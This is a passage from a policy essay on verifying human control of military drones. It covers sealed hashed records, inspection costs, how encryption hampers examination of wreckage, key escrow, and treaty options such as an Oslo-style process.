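### Secrecy and cost

Armies will worry that the records could expose their tactics. Fujimoto and Benz describe this as a common criticism of arms control, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system despite decades of negotiation. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses.

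Sealed records address some of this worry. A well-made hash reveals nothing about the record when a unit deposits it, and after a delay of months most tactical information is out of date. If each part of a record has its own hash, a state can show inspectors ten seconds of the pilot's video without revealing where the control station was. But states would first have to agree on what inspectors may see. According to Fujimoto and Benz, that could include code, training data, logs and the numbers that make up a trained model. Türkiye's delegate in Geneva has already denied any duty to share code or training data.

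Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, partly because armies already record such attacks routinely. This is plausible for equipment on the ground, even with cheap drones. If a control station needs $500 of cameras and storage and flies 200 drones, that adds $2.50 per drone. But a glass box on the drone, at an assumed $50, would add 10% to the price of a $500 drone, and the explosion would probably destroy the box.

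Inspection is a bigger difficulty. The 2013 paper proposes that states register every remotely operated weapon and that inspectors periodically check the glass boxes. Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), and many of them fly only once. Software could automatically deposit a hash for each drone, but inspectors could not visit them all.

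### What encryption takes away

Kallenborn would rely less on states' own records and more on examining drones after an attack. He thinks a drone that seems unable to receive commands would be strong evidence of autonomy, though such a drone might also have been flying to fixed coordinates. He also thinks the lack of a chip designed for AI would be strong evidence against autonomy. This is less convincing, because one of The Fourth Law's target-lock modules uses a Raspberry Pi, an ordinary hobbyist computer, and simple recognition software might run on one too.

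He recognises that encryption could defeat this kind of examination. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies have good reason to encrypt a drone's data, because an enemy who captures the drone intact could otherwise copy its software or learn what it looks for. The drone needs the key in flight, but its builders can make sure the key does not survive a crash.

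Encryption also hides what the software was meant to attack. If Russia had encrypted the modules recovered in July 2026, investigators could not have read the list of object classes, their main evidence that software chose the target.

A deposited hash can't make encrypted files readable. If the unit hashed the encrypted files, a match would show that they had not changed, but not what they contained. If it hashed the readable files, an inspector could check nothing until the state handed over those files or the key. The deposit would then prevent the state from substituting a less incriminating file, but investigators would still depend on the attacker for evidence that they could otherwise have taken from the wreck.

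States could also deposit the keys, using a different key for each drone so that one leak would expose only one drone. They could split each key between two depositaries so that neither could read the software alone. An army at war would probably still refuse, because anyone who obtained both parts of a key could read the software on that drone if the enemy captured it.

### States that break the rules

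Gubrud expects states to avoid using fully autonomous weapons for fear of being caught. This seems too optimistic. A government that ignores investigators, as Russia has ignored the UN commission on Ukraine, could refuse to deposit hashes, or deposit them and withhold the records.

States that follow the rules have more reason to take part, because the records could help them refute false allegations. For example, a sealed recording of an operator choosing the target, if one existed, would have made the Turkish denials about the Kargu-2 much more convincing.

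Some analysts doubt that countries should accept limits their rivals ignore. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control are not strategically defensible on their own, and calls for commitments that other countries can verify. Keeping sealed records is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon, because an army can keep them without changing how it fights. The main drawback is that the records may later incriminate its soldiers.

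AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, suggests that willing states write a treaty without waiting for consensus in Geneva, as states did in the Oslo process that banned cluster munitions. According to the publication, such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but its standards would probably spread. Standards for record-keeping might spread through trade. If several armies bought only drones whose control stations produced sealed records, manufacturers might build the function into every model they sell.

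The same analysis found that the most durable verification systems arose when undetected cheating could threaten adversaries' survival and they had no other way to discover it. Cheap drones don't fit those conditions well, because a single hidden autonomous strike rarely threatens a state's survival and investigators have so far been able to learn something from wreckage. As more armies encrypt their software, investigators will learn less from wreckage, and agreed records will become more valuable.

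Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. According to War on the Rocks, the numbers each side proposed in the nuclear test-ban talks were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not technical findings. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. States could make a similar compromise over drones by requiring sealed records for piloted drones but not for those that fly without a link.
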